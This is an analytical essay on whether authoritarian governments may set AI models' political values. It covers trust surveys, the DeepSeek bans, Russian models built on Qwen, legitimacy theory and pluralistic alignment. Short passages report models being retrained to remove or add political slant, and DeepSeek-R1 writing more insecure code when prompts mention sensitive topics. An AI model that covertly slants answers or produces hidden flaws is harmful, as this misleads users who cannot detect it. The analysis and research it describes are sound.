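In a 2025 survey of 25 countries, a median of 27 percent of adults trusted China to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37 percent who trusted the United States and 53 percent who trusted the European Union (Pew Research Center, *How People Around the World View AI*, 2025). Opinion varied a great deal by country. The National (2025) reported that people in Indonesia, South Africa, Kenya and Nigeria were more likely to trust China than the United States.

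Pew asked again in 2026 about trust in China and the US on AI, this time in 37 countries. The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026) lists Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan and Sri Lanka among the countries where people trusted China more. Users in Dhaka or Nairobi may therefore be less suspicious of a Chinese model than users in Berlin.

People can also think highly of China's technology without trusting China. *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* (Constantin, 2026) reports a poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries by the consultancy Public First. Clear majorities in 11 countries, including Canada, Britain and France, believed China was ahead of the United States in AI capability, but China trailed on trust.

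These polls are only indirect evidence of whether users would believe a model's political answers, because Pew asked about regulating AI, not about trusting a chatbot. People might think China regulates technology competently and still doubt DeepSeek's account of the 1989 protests, or distrust the Chinese government and still let Qwen correct a spreadsheet. The polls are even weaker evidence of whether users would endorse such a model, since that depends on knowing what it avoids and who required it to.

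### The stated grounds for bans

Governments that restrict Chinese models have mostly cited data security. In July 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them from their systems. The order became public in October. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) quotes the risks listed in the order, none of which involves DeepSeek's answers about politics: DeepSeek's servers are in China, Chinese law gives the authorities broad access to private companies' infrastructure, prompts could reveal sensitive information, and the models or the phone app could contain security flaws.

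Chinese models routinely describe Taiwan as part of China, which gives it a reason to object to their content. But when its digital ministry barred government agencies and critical infrastructure from using DeepSeek in January 2025, it cited data crossing the border and possible leaks, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Digital Affairs adopted order blocking use of DeepSeek products*. NASA also banned DeepSeek that day, in a memo quoted by LexBlog that forbade staff to use it with the agency's data or on its devices.

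Data security is a weaker objection to an open-weight model that runs on the user's own computer, because it need not send anything to China. But the American order also covers other companies' products built on DeepSeek, wherever they run. The possibility of hidden flaws in the model could justify including those products, even though the location of DeepSeek's servers could not. China's foreign ministry rejected the whole order, and its spokesperson accused the United States of "overstretching" national security, according to *DeepSeek fires back at U.S. federal agency ban* (Chan, 2026).

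Some officials also object to what the models say. In a 2026 report that gave CEIAS the idea for its experiment, Estonia's foreign intelligence service found that DeepSeek hid key information about Estonia's security and inserted Chinese propaganda, which the service called a threat. Governments may still prefer to base a ban on data security, because leaks are easier to define than slant and a ban on political content would look like censorship.

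These restrictions cover officials and government systems. The American order does not cover private or personal use (Udinmwen, 2026, *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*), so a civil servant in Washington can still use DeepSeek at home.

### Russian models with Chinese foundations

Russia shows how one authoritarian state can accept another's technology. Its 2026 law defines a "sovereign" model as one that a Russian company developed entirely by itself, controlling every stage and storing the data in Russia. A "national" model may include openly available foreign components. bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026) describes tests by Novaya Gazeta Europe, an exiled Russian newspaper, which concluded that the main models from Yandex, T-Bank, the phone operator MTS and the online retailer Wildberries all rest on Qwen,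 a Chinese model. The only exception was GigaChat, from the state-run bank Sber, whose developers acknowledged taking inspiration from DeepSeek, which is also Chinese.

Russian developers have practical reasons to build on Qwen, a Chinese model. Sanctions have cut them off from the best chips since 2022, and together they have $1.5 billion to $2.5 billion for AI hardware, while four American companies plan to invest more than $600 billion in 2026. Yandex says in its documentation that starting from Qwen's parameters instead of random ones makes training roughly ten times faster.

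Yandex builds one of its models on a "base" version of Qwen, which normally means a model that has been pretrained but not post-trained. The Yandex model is therefore shaped by what Alibaba included in or left out of the training text, but Yandex sets its own rules about what to refuse. This suits a government that wants to control answers about Russia and cares less about answers on Taiwan. But the two states' official histories conflict in places. Chinese textbooks describe the nineteenth-century treaties that gave Russia its Far Eastern territory as unequal, and a Russian official might be unhappy to find that view in a "national" model.

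Russia has accepted Chinese models, but Russian companies run them themselves and keep the data. Russia still depends on China to publish new ones. Chan reports that in October 2026 Beijing proposed restricting exports of certain advanced AI models. China could stop Yandex from getting the next model, though it could not recall one that Yandex has already downloaded.

### Retraining a published model

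A study cited by CEIAS found that DeepSeek-R1 avoided some subjects even when run on a private computer. People who download a model have to retrain it to remove such restrictions.

In February 2025, the American search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek-R1 that it had retrained to answer questions on subjects censored in China. Perplexity tested the model on more than 1,000 questions and reported that it no longer avoided them and reasoned about as well as before. This suggests that a company can undo much of the censorship without making the model worse at other tasks. But Perplexity was testing its own product, and a model that stops avoiding a subject may still give a slanted account of it. Retraining on a few hundred subjects may also leave censorship in place on others that nobody thought to test.

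Developers can also retrain a model in the other direction, as Waight and colleagues did when they made a small American model more favourable to China. A user who knows only that a model originally came from Meta or Alibaba therefore can't tell whether other developers have since changed its views.

The number of adapted models does not show how many developers have tried to change a model's politics. Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face's count of 151,448 models derived from Qwen, but these include versions for particular jobs and compressed copies that run on cheaper hardware. A company that adapts Qwen to answer questions about train tickets has little reason to check what the model says about Xinjiang. The company's customers may not know that the assistant is based on Qwen.

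### Noticing a slanted answer

Users can object to a model's political values only if they notice them, and slant is harder to notice than a refusal. The research assistants in Waight and colleagues' study usually noticed a difference between Chinese and English answers, but they had been told to compare the two side by side. An ordinary user sees only one answer and is usually focused on another task.

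A reader might recognise the official line in a model's answer and not mind it, or miss it and still not be persuaded. Pan and Xu, Liu and colleagues, and CEIAS all measured what models write, not what readers believe afterwards. To measure belief, researchers could randomly assign people to read either a state-aligned answer or an independent one, tell half of each group who had shaped the model, and question everyone again some weeks later. If knowing who had shaped the model made no difference to what people believed, labels on such models would do little good.

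### Code, a history lesson and a leaflet

Suppose that Iran or North Korea released a capable model, both as a free website and as downloadable parameters. A web developer in Nairobi wants to use it to write code for a clinic's booking system, a history lesson for an evening class, and a leaflet for a protest. Because this model is hypothetical, the evidence has to come from Chinese models.

The code is the easiest to accept because the developer can test the booking form, see whether appointments appear in the right place, and have a colleague review the code. But security flaws don't show up in ordinary use, and politics can affect even code. CEIAS cites research by the security company CrowdStrike, which found that DeepSeek-R1 wrote insecure code about 19 percent of the time. Mentioning a politically sensitive setting, such as Tibet, raised the likelihood of severe flaws by up to half,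 even though the task wasn't political. Nobody knows whether an Iranian model would have a similar weakness. With patients' records at stake, the developer should have the code checked and run the model privately instead of sending anything to a server in Tehran.

The clinic would also need a reason to choose this model. Dozens of others write good code, and sanctions might make it illegal to pay an Iranian or North Korean supplier. A slightly lower price would hardly be worth the trouble. Accepting the model for this task would be more reasonable if it were the only one that worked on the clinic's old computers.

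How well a North Korean model would handle the history lesson depends on the subject. Chinese models generally gave CEIAS clear answers about other countries' history, so it might explain Kenya's independence well. But North Korea's official position on the Korean War is that the South attacked first in June 1950, whereas the historical evidence shows that the North invaded. If the model stated the official version confidently, a teacher who didn't know the subject might pass it on to thirty students who hadn't chosen the model.

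Disclosure helps most in the classroom. If a teacher tells students that an account of the Korean War comes from a North Korean model, they can compare it with another account and learn something about North Korea as well as about the war. An Iranian model might be useful on the 1953 coup, in which the United States and Britain helped to overthrow Iran's prime minister, because the Iranian state has a strong reason to describe their part in detail. The state has much less reason to describe its mass executions of prisoners in 1988. A teacher could accept such a model as one source among several, but not if it supplied the text of a textbook app without being named.

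Whether a model will help write a protest leaflet depends on whom the protest is against. The Chinese models that Liu and colleagues tested were far more willing to help with political action abroad than in China. If an Iranian model behaved similarly, it would probably help with a leaflet about fuel taxes in Nairobi and refuse one about the treatment of women in Iran. A user could get the second leaflet from another model within a minute, so the refusal would do little harm. It would be more troubling if many people used a model that willingly helped with protests against Iran's enemies and refused all others. Such a model would make some causes easier to organise than others, and no single user would see the pattern.

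The answers change if the developer is an Iranian exile with parents in Shiraz. The exile is better able to spot a false account of Iranian history, but takes a far greater risk by using the model. China requires providers to report users who break the law, and an Iranian service might well do the same. Typing a request for the leaflet into the website could endanger the parents, whether or not the model wrote it. Running a downloaded copy on a computer without an internet connection would remove most of that danger, but the model's answers would still be slanted. A label saying that the government controls the service would warn the exile, but would not make the service safer to use.

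Language matters too, because it determines which other models people can use. A North Korean refugee in Seoul who wants a model that writes good Korean can choose between several from South Korean companies, including LG and Kakao. If Persian speakers had fewer good models to choose from, an Iranian model that wrote much better Persian than its rivals would attract even exiles who rejected its government's values. They might use it every day for letters and homework, so high download counts would not show that users accepted those values.

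## When does a government have the right to set an AI system's values?

Almost everyone accepts that a government may forbid chatbots from explaining how to build a bomb. Forbidding them from criticising the ruling party is much harder to justify, yet China's rules prohibit both. Whether a government has the right to impose either rule is a question of normative legitimacy, which doesn't depend on whether people obey the rule or think it proper.

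Philosophers developed the main accounts of legitimacy for the state as a whole. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, apply three of them to automated decision systems, such as software that helps judges decide who should await trial in prison. They argue that an already legitimate power needs no second justification unless automation changes who holds it or what they can do with it. By that reasoning, a government's right to license broadcasters would not automatically extend to a system that also answers private questions and helps people write letters.

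### The case for the state

A defender of state control can argue from sovereignty, the principle that each state governs its own territory without interference from others. All states regulate schools and broadcasting, and a chatbot that millions of people consult could come to matter as much as either. Somebody has to decide what the chatbot says about religion, the family and the nation. If the Iranian government doesn't, a company in California will, and Iranians have no vote on who runs that company.

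In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), a theory of how liberal societies should treat other societies, Rawls gives part of this argument a moral basis. He argues that a people's self-determination matters because it is good for people to belong to a particular culture and take part in its public life. Outsiders who insist that every society become liberal may cause resentment and hold back reforms that would have come from within.

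Another argument is based on public order. Thomas Hobbes held that people without a ruler live in fear for their lives, so it is rational for them to obey anyone who can protect them, even a conqueror (*Political Legitimacy*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2010). Where religious or ethnic violence is a danger, a chatbot that repeats false rumours could get people killed. The defender can also cite surveys in which about 90 percent of Chinese citizens say they support the Communist Party.

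Sovereignty is a claim against other states. Even if other countries have a duty not to interfere, that doesn't show that the Chinese government may decide what Chinese citizens can learn. Similarly, if a man reads his wife's letters, the neighbours may have no right to break into the house and stop him, but that doesn't give him a right to read them. Rawls also says that since the Second World War, human rights have limited what governments may do even within their own borders.

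The argument from public order justifies rules against incitement, but it needs a limit. In Hobbes's theory, a ruler who provides protection has full authority, so holding power is almost the same as having a right to it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Bernard Williams agreed that security is the first thing people need from a state, but held that the state must also justify how it provides that security. A state would find it hard to justify stopping someone from writing a complaint about pensions on the grounds that this prevents riots.

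Iranians can fairly complain that they have no control over a foreign company that sets a chatbot's values, and the company's authority over its users needs its own justification. But they would have no more control over a chatbot run by a government they cannot remove.

### Consent

John Locke held that nobody can be "subjected to the political power of another without his own consent". Few people have ever explicitly agreed to a government, so Locke also allowed for tacit consent, which some philosophers infer from a person's continued residence in a country. David Hume objected that nearly all states began in violence, so the original agreement is a fiction.

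Staying in North Korea is not tacit consent, because leaving without permission is a crime. Many Chinese citizens can emigrate, but someone who stays in Chengdu because of a job and an elderly mother has hardly agreed to a list of forbidden keywords. Stone and Mittelstadt require consent to be informed and voluntary, so people must understand what they are agreeing to and have a reasonable alternative. Users in China cannot inspect the keyword lists, and all the chatbots legally available to them follow the same rules.

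Democracies would also struggle to pass a test of consent. Most British citizens never agreed to be governed by the British state, and a person who needs a bail hearing can't choose a court that doesn't use software. Consent works better on a small scale. If members of a church subscribe to a chatbot knowing that it follows the church's doctrine, and can cancel whenever they like, the church has a good claim to set that chatbot's values. Locke didn't think consent was enough to justify a government, even when people had given it. He held that a government that violates natural law loses its authority, whatever people agreed to.

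### Elections and equal influence

Stone and Mittelstadt argue that power is objectionable because of the inequality between those who decide and those who must comply. They don't base the objection on lost freedom, since living with others always restricts a person's freedom. Democracy removes that inequality if everyone has the same influence over the decision. Jean-Jacques Rousseau went further, arguing that laws are legitimate only if citizens take an active part in justifying them.

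China's 2023 measures fail this test because citizens could not vote out the seven government bodies that issued them. An elected parliament passed Russia's law, but Russian elections are not free. The problem with the test is that China's ban on bomb instructions fails it along with the ban on criticism, since the same unelected officials made both.

An illegitimate government can still be justified in enforcing a particular rule. Stone and Mittelstadt give the example of apartheid South Africa, whose government had no right to rule but was right to enforce the law against murder, because preventing murder was important enough to outweigh the government's lack of authority. Nothing comparable outweighs the lack of authority behind an illegitimate government's ban on criticising it.

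An elected parliament could also pass a law requiring models to praise the government. The principle of equal influence counts against that law even if a majority supports it, because people who can't find criticism of the government, or get help writing their own, will have less influence over the next election than the government's supporters. The democratic account therefore limits what a majority may do to a model, as well as who may do it.

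### Service to the governed

An authoritarian government has a better chance of having this right under Joseph Raz's account, which doesn't require elections. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz asks what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's, and he answers with the normal justification thesis. Under this thesis, one party has authority over another if the second would better follow the reasons that already apply to them by obeying the first than by relying on their own judgement.

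Suppose a father in Shanghai wants to keep his daughter safe. He can't examine every companion app himself, so he will probably protect her better by relying on the government's rule that such apps must not encourage suicide. The government therefore has authority over him on this matter, whether or not it was elected. Now suppose his daughter is writing an essay on the Tiananmen Square protests and wants to know what happened. She will do worse at this if she defers to the government's rules on political content, so it has no authority over her on that subject.

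An official might reply that the truth about 1989 threatens the country's stability, which the daughter has reason to want and which matters more than one essay. This reply rightly appeals to the daughter's own reasons, but officials would have to show that citizens are better off not knowing, judged by the citizens' own reasons. The officials who make that judgement also have the most to lose if the facts come out.

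Stone and Mittelstadt object more generally to accounts that base the right to rule on good results. A careful, kind and excellent investor would manage a reckless friend's money better than the friend does, but this gives them no right to take over the friend's bank account. Raz's full theory partly answers this objection by exempting matters on which it is more important for people to decide for themselves than to decide well. Political opinions are a strong candidate for that exemption.

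*Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* argues that the normal justification thesis also fails to explain what makes a democracy's authority legitimate. A tax law may bind citizens who voted against it, even if they would have spent the money better. Raz's theory starts from one party directing another, but in a democracy the people who make the rules are roughly the same people who must follow them.

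Good performance is a less precise basis for a government's right to set an AI system's values. Hume, and later Jeremy Bentham, justified government by its benefits, and China's government can point to decades of rising incomes. But good economic policy does not show that a government is a good judge of history, just as a surgeon's skill does not make them an authority on a patient's marriage. People also need evidence to judge a government's performance. If models may not discuss a famine, people who rely on them can't count it against the government.

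### Reasons that all citizens could accept

Immanuel Kant replaced actual consent with a test of whether all citizens could have consented to a law. He denied that people ever have a right to revolt, but he insisted on "freedom of the pen", the citizen's right to say publicly what the ruler has done wrong. So even on a view this deferential to rulers, a ruler who makes AI models conceal official misconduct exceeds their rights.

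Rawls developed his account of legitimacy for societies whose members disagree about religion and morality. In his account, political power is legitimate only if it follows a constitution whose essentials all citizens, as reasonable and rational people, can endorse. Officials must therefore justify the basic rules with reasons that others can share, such as equality before the law, and can't rely on the truth of one religion or philosophy. Citizens of every outlook can accept a rule that bars AI models from explaining how to build a bomb, but a Buddhist in Tibet or a liberal in Beijing has good reason to reject a requirement that models uphold the leadership of the Communist Party.

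Shared reasons don't settle every question. Stone and Mittelstadt give the example of software that predicts whether a defendant will commit another crime. Reasonable people disagree about how many harmless defendants it is acceptable to lock up to stop one dangerous one. A chatbot's designers face a similar choice about how many harmless requests it may refuse in order to block a dangerous one. A constitution can rule out political censorship, but people have to decide through ordinary politics how cautious a model should be about chemistry.

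In Rawls's theory, reasonable citizens are those who offer others fair terms of cooperation as equals, whether or not they agree with the government. Rejecting socialist values therefore doesn't make someone unreasonable, even if an official claims it does. Rawls concedes that there is no way to prove this definition is right, and a government that doesn't regard its citizens as free and equal can reject the whole test.

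### Decent societies and outlaw states

Rawls distinguishes between kinds of non-democratic government. A society can be "decent" without being liberal if it leaves other societies in peace, respects basic human rights, and has laws that officials sincerely believe serve the common good. Its government must also consult the people by hearing and answering representatives of every group, though people need not vote as individuals.

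Rawls illustrates this with an invented country, Kazanistan, where Islam is the favoured religion and only Muslims can hold the highest offices. People of other faiths can practise their religion without fear and serve as senior officers in the army. Representatives of the various groups meet in assemblies and raise objections to the government's policies, and the government has to reply. Such objections have already led to reforms in women's rights.

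A chatbot in Kazanistan could probably favour Islam, as a state school there might, but it could not encourage contempt for other faiths. It is less obvious whether the government could make it suppress political criticism. Rawls insists on roughly the human rights in Articles 3 to 18 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Freedom of expression is in Article 19, so a decent society may restrict speech more than a liberal one. But its officials may not dismiss critics as incompetent, and critics may protest again if an answer does not satisfy them. A model that refused to state a minority's complaint would obstruct this process of protest and reply. Kazanistan could therefore let its chatbot present the official view, as long as the chatbot also presented the objections.

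Societies outside this category are of three types. A benevolent absolutism respects human rights but gives its people no meaningful part in political decisions. Its government would have a weaker claim than Kazanistan's to decide what models say about politics, although it could still defend ordinary safety rules. A burdened society cannot develop decent institutions because of its history or poverty. An outlaw state wages aggressive war or violates human rights.

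Rawls did not classify the governments this debate is mostly about, but his definitions leave little doubt about several of them. North Korea runs prison camps and uses forced labour. Russia invaded Ukraine. Iran's authorities responded to the protests of January 2026 with killings, and *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) says the death toll may have exceeded thirty thousand.

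China is the most debatable case, because it trades peacefully with most of the world and its government consults people on some policies. However, Rawls classes a state as an outlaw if it has a policy of violating the human rights of certain minorities, even if it threatens no neighbour. The mass detentions in Xinjiang fit that description. Consultation on AI rules has also been selective. Developers helped to write China's standard for testing models, but there is no sign that Uyghurs or imprisoned dissidents were represented.

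The classification determines how other states should treat a country. They should accept a decent society as an equal and not impose sanctions to make it liberal, though their citizens remain free to criticise it. They may put pressure on an outlaw state, such as by refusing it economic assistance, but may use force only in grave cases. No one has a duty to use either kind of state's chatbot or believe its answers. An outlaw state can still impose some rules that are not wrong, such as the South African law against murder.

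The philosopher Audard considers Rawls's criteria for tolerating non-liberal societies too relaxed because they allow too many limits on human rights, while cultural relativists such as John Gray find his theory too Western to apply to the whole world. It may also be that no society meets Rawls's standard of decency. Some writers think that only democracies reliably protect human rights, and Rawls accepts that history may prove them right. Even then, the category of decent societies would show what an authoritarian government would have to change to gain a better claim to set an AI system's values.

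### Measuring popular support

A government might justify its authority by its popularity rather than by a philosophical theory. The China Project's *Do Chinese people support their government?* describes a study by Harvard's Ash Center that surveyed more than 31,000 Chinese citizens between 2003 and 2016 and found that people were generally happier with their government than before. But the article warns that such figures may not reflect how well the government performs.

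One reason for doubt is that people who fear the police might read their survey answers may say they are satisfied when they aren't. The economist Timur Kuran called this preference falsification.

Researchers can reduce this problem with a list experiment. They divide the respondents into two groups at random and show the first group three harmless statements. The second group sees the same three and a sensitive one, such as "I support Comrade Xi Jinping's leadership". Everyone reports only how many of the statements they agree with, so nobody has to reveal which ones. The calculation is simple:

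estimated support = average number in the second group − average number in the first group

If the averages were 2.3 and 1.6, the difference of 0.7 would mean that about 70 percent of people agree with the sensitive statement. The researchers learn this without finding out whether any particular person agrees.

The anthropologist Hickel, in *Support for government in China*, collects the results of several such experiments:

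| Published | What the sensitive statement concerned | Estimated share who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Trust in national leaders | 62% |
| 2019 | Confidence in the national government | 66% |
| 2022 | Support for the central government | 77% |
| 2022 | Support for local government | 67% |
| 2024 | Support for Xi Jinping | 65–70% |

An earlier experiment found a difference of only 4 points between direct and indirect questions. However, some of its harmless statements were about things others could check, such as how often a person attended sports matches, so respondents may have felt less anonymous. A web survey reported in *Self-Censorship in Authoritarian States* found that direct questions overstated support by 16 to 22 points, with the largest gaps among wealthy, urban, female and younger people.

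The surveys behind the 2024 figure, conducted in 2020, show how much answers can depend on the way a question is asked. When asked directly, about 94 percent of respondents said they supported Xi, and only 8 percent of those unwilling to protest gave fear as the reason. In the list experiment, nearly 40 percent of all respondents agreed that fear kept them from protesting. More than 85 percent said openly that China's system of government was the best for the country, but just over half agreed in the list experiment.

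Ethnic minorities seem to have hidden their views the most. They expressed more support for Xi than the Han majority when asked directly, but about 20 points less in the list experiment. This matters for AI rules because some of the most heavily censored subjects, such as Tibet and Xinjiang, concern these minorities, so the people with the strongest grounds to object are also the least likely to say so in a survey.

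Preference falsification is more common in some authoritarian countries than in others. In Russia in 2015, Timothy Frye and colleagues estimated support for Vladimir Putin at about 80 percent using list experiments, compared with 87 percent using direct questions. Blair, Coppock and Moor combined 21 studies and found that people overstated their support for authoritarian governments by 14 percentage points on average. The Russian estimate predates the full-scale invasion of Ukraine and the laws against discrediting the army, so it is weak evidence of opinion there now.

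List experiments have errors of their own. A respondent who reports agreeing with none of the four statements reveals that they don't support the leader, so a frightened person may add one to the count, which would make the estimate of support too high. Bored respondents may undercount a longer list, which would make the estimate too low.

The corrected figures still show majority support for the Chinese leadership, as Hickel's collection shows. Critics who say that Chinese citizens obey only out of fear go beyond this evidence. But the surveys covered leaders and institutions, and none of the results shows that people want a chatbot to hide the events of 1989 from them. A person could admire Xi and still want an honest answer. Majority support also would not give the government a right to silence the remaining third.

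Iran's government would find it harder to make this argument. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe protests by millions of people in all 31 provinces in January 2026, the largest since 1979. In North Korea, no outside researcher could run a list experiment, and few people there would believe a promise of anonymity.

### Support that the model helps to produce

Even people who answer honestly may hold opinions that the government has shaped by controlling what they can find out. A list experiment corrects for fear of answering honestly, but it can't correct for this influence because it doesn't measure how people formed their opinions.

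A government cannot justify its control of a model by citing public support that depends on that control. Suppose it makes the model leave out official failures. People who rely on the model then think better of the government, and the government presents their approval as permission to keep controlling the model. Similarly, a company director who hid losses from shareholders could not defend the concealment by pointing out that they had voted to keep the director on.

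This objection rests on Williams's principle that people's acceptance of a justification doesn't count if the power being justified produced that acceptance. Rawls relies on a related idea when he argues that ordinary people in an outlaw state are not responsible for its wars, even if they were enthusiastic about them, because they are often kept in ignorance and swayed by propaganda. If propaganda can relieve people of responsibility for what they supported, their support should also count for less as authorisation.

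Researchers have shown that Chinese models often give the official account, but not how much those answers change what users believe. Schools and state television have probably had a larger effect so far. In the 2020 surveys, direct questions showed no difference in support by education, but most of the list experiments found more support among people with a college education than among people who had left school early. The official curriculum may explain this difference, or graduates may simply have benefited more from the system. But the objection doesn't depend on the model having a large influence, because a government that prevents people from learning the relevant facts makes their approval poor evidence of what they would think if they knew them.

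People who have had few opportunities may also come to want less and believe that less is all they deserve, a point Gabriel takes from the economist Amartya Sen. A citizen who has never been able to criticise an official may sincerely say they don't miss it. A model built to satisfy that citizen's preferences would then treat a preference produced by censorship as a reason for more censorship.

AI systems can mislead rulers as well. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that systems trained on the behaviour of a frightened population learn from evasive and censored signals. If a government used such a system to find out whether its policies were popular, it could mistake silence for agreement.

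Defenders of authoritarian governments can fairly reply that democracies shape opinion too. American children pledge allegiance to the flag, governments pay for advertising campaigns, and public broadcasters decide what counts as news. Outside influences shape everyone's political opinions, so if influence were enough to make support worthless, no government could claim meaningful support.

The reply shows that influence alone can't be the problem, so the question is whether people can discover and correct it. An American student who doubts the official account of the Vietnam War can find hostile histories in the school library, publish another one, and vote against the politicians who set the curriculum. A government whose critics have all these means can reasonably treat continued support as informative. This is a matter of degree, and an elected government that controlled most of the media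 and required models to favour it would weaken its claim for the same reason.

A government confident of its public support could test it by lifting the political restrictions on models and news for several years, then surveying people anonymously about them. If most people wanted the restrictions back, that result would deserve far more weight than any survey taken so far, though it would not settle what the government owed to those who disagreed.

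### Users who are not its subjects

All these arguments are weaker when the user lives abroad. A teacher in Nairobi has no vote in China and doesn't depend on Chinese police for protection. The approval of two-thirds of Chinese citizens doesn't give their government authority over her.

The Chinese government could argue that it claims no authority over a teacher abroad who uses a Chinese model. Its rules for generative AI apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, and nobody makes her download the model. An open-weight model is like an exported newspaper, which readers can ignore. This is a good argument where users know what they are getting and have alternatives, because valid consent requires both. It doesn't cover her students, who may not know which model wrote their worksheet.

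Influence can also gradually turn into power. Stone and Mittelstadt define power as the ability to make decisions alone that affect other people's interests, and they note that people become less willing to question an institution as it becomes part of daily life. If Kenya's schools, banks and ministries all built their services on one foreign model, Kenyans could no longer easily switch to another. Whoever set that model's answers on land disputes or elections would then need some right to do so, and a foreign government would have none. In Rawls's account, even a decent society may seek influence abroad only in ways that respect other societies' independence and civil liberties.

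Exiles are a special case because their government may still claim them as citizens. Under Locke's theory, fleeing Iran is a clear sign that a person does not consent to its government. That government no longer protects them and may be the main threat to their safety, so it has no claim on them under Hobbes's argument either.

A simpler arrangement would be for each society to align its AI with the principles of justice that its own members endorse. Gabriel finds this attractive but thinks it can only partly succeed. Some practices are oppressive even if most people in a society support them, and the right to determine how AI is used does not belong to "whoever happens to govern a territory". Societies with acceptable but different principles can still come into conflict. It may also be impossible to divide advanced AI neatly by country. Governments have tried to localise the internet, but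 its basic design still affects everyone who uses it.

Gabriel argues that correct principles may not be enough for AI that operates on this scale. If a committee in Geneva wrote a faultless set of principles and a company built them into every model in the world, people in Lagos and Lima could still object that nobody had asked them. The committee could not prove it was right to people who reasoned well from different moral beliefs, so it would in effect be imposing its views on them. Voting and public discussion can show that people have actively endorsed the principles, and this endorsement makes the principles binding in a way that correctness alone does not. Gabriel thinks that less powerful systems may not need such endorsement.

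No existing institution could collect such endorsement from the whole world, and Gabriel leaves open whether the process should represent individuals or states. The choice matters a great deal for people under authoritarian rule. If states voted, a Chinese official would speak for 1.4 billion people, including those the government had imprisoned for expressing their views. A vote by individuals would require the government to first let them hear the arguments and answer without fear.

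## Does respect for pluralism require accepting authoritarian values?

People who sincerely share their government's values have a claim to models that reflect them, but pluralism does not require treating official values as the values of everyone the government rules. Developers can easily confuse official values with the values people actually hold, because the methods for making models pluralistic rely on what people say, and people under authoritarian rule often hide what they think.

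### Three kinds of pluralistic model

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore et al., 2024) defines three ways for a model to be pluralistic. It can show the whole range of reasonable answers to a question (Overton pluralism), take on a particular perspective on request (steerable pluralism), or give each answer as often as a chosen population would (distributional pluralism).

Under what Sorensen and colleagues call Overton pluralism, a model presents all the reasonable answers to a question. They count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if large parts of the population would agree with it. They put answers that can be conclusively verified in a separate category, so a model need not offer a second side on whether soldiers killed civilians in Beijing in 1989. The model should include official values that have wide support. Many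 people believe that one-party rule keeps China stable, for example, and the model should present their case alongside the case against it. This kind of pluralism does not support a government that wants only its own position to appear.

But somebody has to decide which answers are reasonable. One method Sorensen and colleagues suggest is to survey a population, group similar answers and drop those with too little support. They also allow "top-down restrictions", for instance for safety. An authoritarian government could exploit both. Criticism that people are afraid to voice would have little support in the survey, and officials could class any that remained as a threat to national security. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a small model to give several perspectives in one answer. It describes the aim as covering defensible views within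 the "socially acceptable window", which in North Korea includes little besides the government's position.

A steerable model can answer a question in a way consistent with a given attribute, such as a culture, a value or a school of political thought. The implications for official values depend on who chooses the attribute. If users choose it, a student in Chengdu can ask for a Marxist account of the 1911 Revolution and then for a liberal one. A model that could give only the Marxist account would not be steerable. Sorensen and colleagues object to models so heavily aligned to one outlook that people who don't share it cannot use them.

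If governments choose the attribute, the same technical ability can be used to supply censorship to order. In *Russia says its AI lacks the brains but excels at traditional values*, the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media reports that an executive of Sberbank, the Russian bank that makes GigaChat, said foreign partners can download the model but lack the specialists to stop it from generating content that their country considers undesirable. He reported strong demand for that service from countries that cannot afford to develop their own models.

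Distributional pluralism has a precise definition. For any question,

probability that the model gives an answer = share of the population that would give it

This is useful for simulating a survey or studying a culture. It also looks fair to governments and critics alike, since each view appears in the model's answers in proportion to its number of supporters. Sorensen and colleagues note that the model repeats common views more often even when they are harmful, and that somebody must first choose the population. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) identifies surveys as a key tool for this kind of alignment, because developers can compare a model's answers directly with a population's. But people living under an authoritarian government may not tell a surveyor what they believe, so the developer can only match the model to what they are willing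 to say.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose that 90 percent of a population voices support for its government but only 65 percent supports it privately. These numbers are illustrative, though the gap is similar to those that list experiments have found in China. Suppose also that only critics hide their views. Among 1,000 people, the figures would be:

| | Voice support | Voice criticism | Total |
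|---|---|---|---|
| Privately support | 650 | 0 | 650 |
| Privately oppose | 250 | 100 | 350 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

Suppose 35 percent of a country's population is critical of the government, but only about 10 percent say so in a survey because the other critics are afraid. If a developer trains a model to match the survey, then when 1,000 users ask whether the government is doing a good job, about 900 will get a favourable answer and 100 an unfavourable one. The model matches the survey perfectly but underrepresents critics. A larger survey wouldn't help, because the extra respondents would have the same reasons to be afraid.

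The 250 silent critics make up 71 percent of all critics. The 100 who speak are unlikely to be typical of the rest. They may be unusually brave, or have no job or children to lose. A nurse who worries about her pension and her son's university place says nothing, so the model learns little about why people like her are dissatisfied.

Post-training could make the imbalance worse. Sorensen and colleagues compared several models before and after post-training and found that it generally made their answers less varied and less like those of real populations. If it squared the odds in this example, 9 to 1 would become 81 to 1, and about one user in 82 would see a critical answer.

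The same survey would also distort an Overton-pluralistic model. If the developer dropped every view with less than 15 percent support, criticism of the government would disappear from the model's answers, although 35 percent of people privately agree with it. Support for the government might even count as correct, because Sorensen and colleagues also treat an answer as correct if the overwhelming majority of people from various backgrounds would agree with it.

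Training a model to match the opinions people state publicly also helps to keep them silent. Imagine a teacher who would criticise the government openly if she thought that at least 30 percent of people agreed with her. The true figure is 35 percent, but the model's answers lead her to believe it is about 10 percent, so she keeps quiet. The next survey counts her as a government supporter, and the developer uses it to train the next model, so fear distorts that model's answers too. The size of this effect depends on how far people treat a chatbot's answers as a guide to public opinion, which nobody has measured under such conditions.

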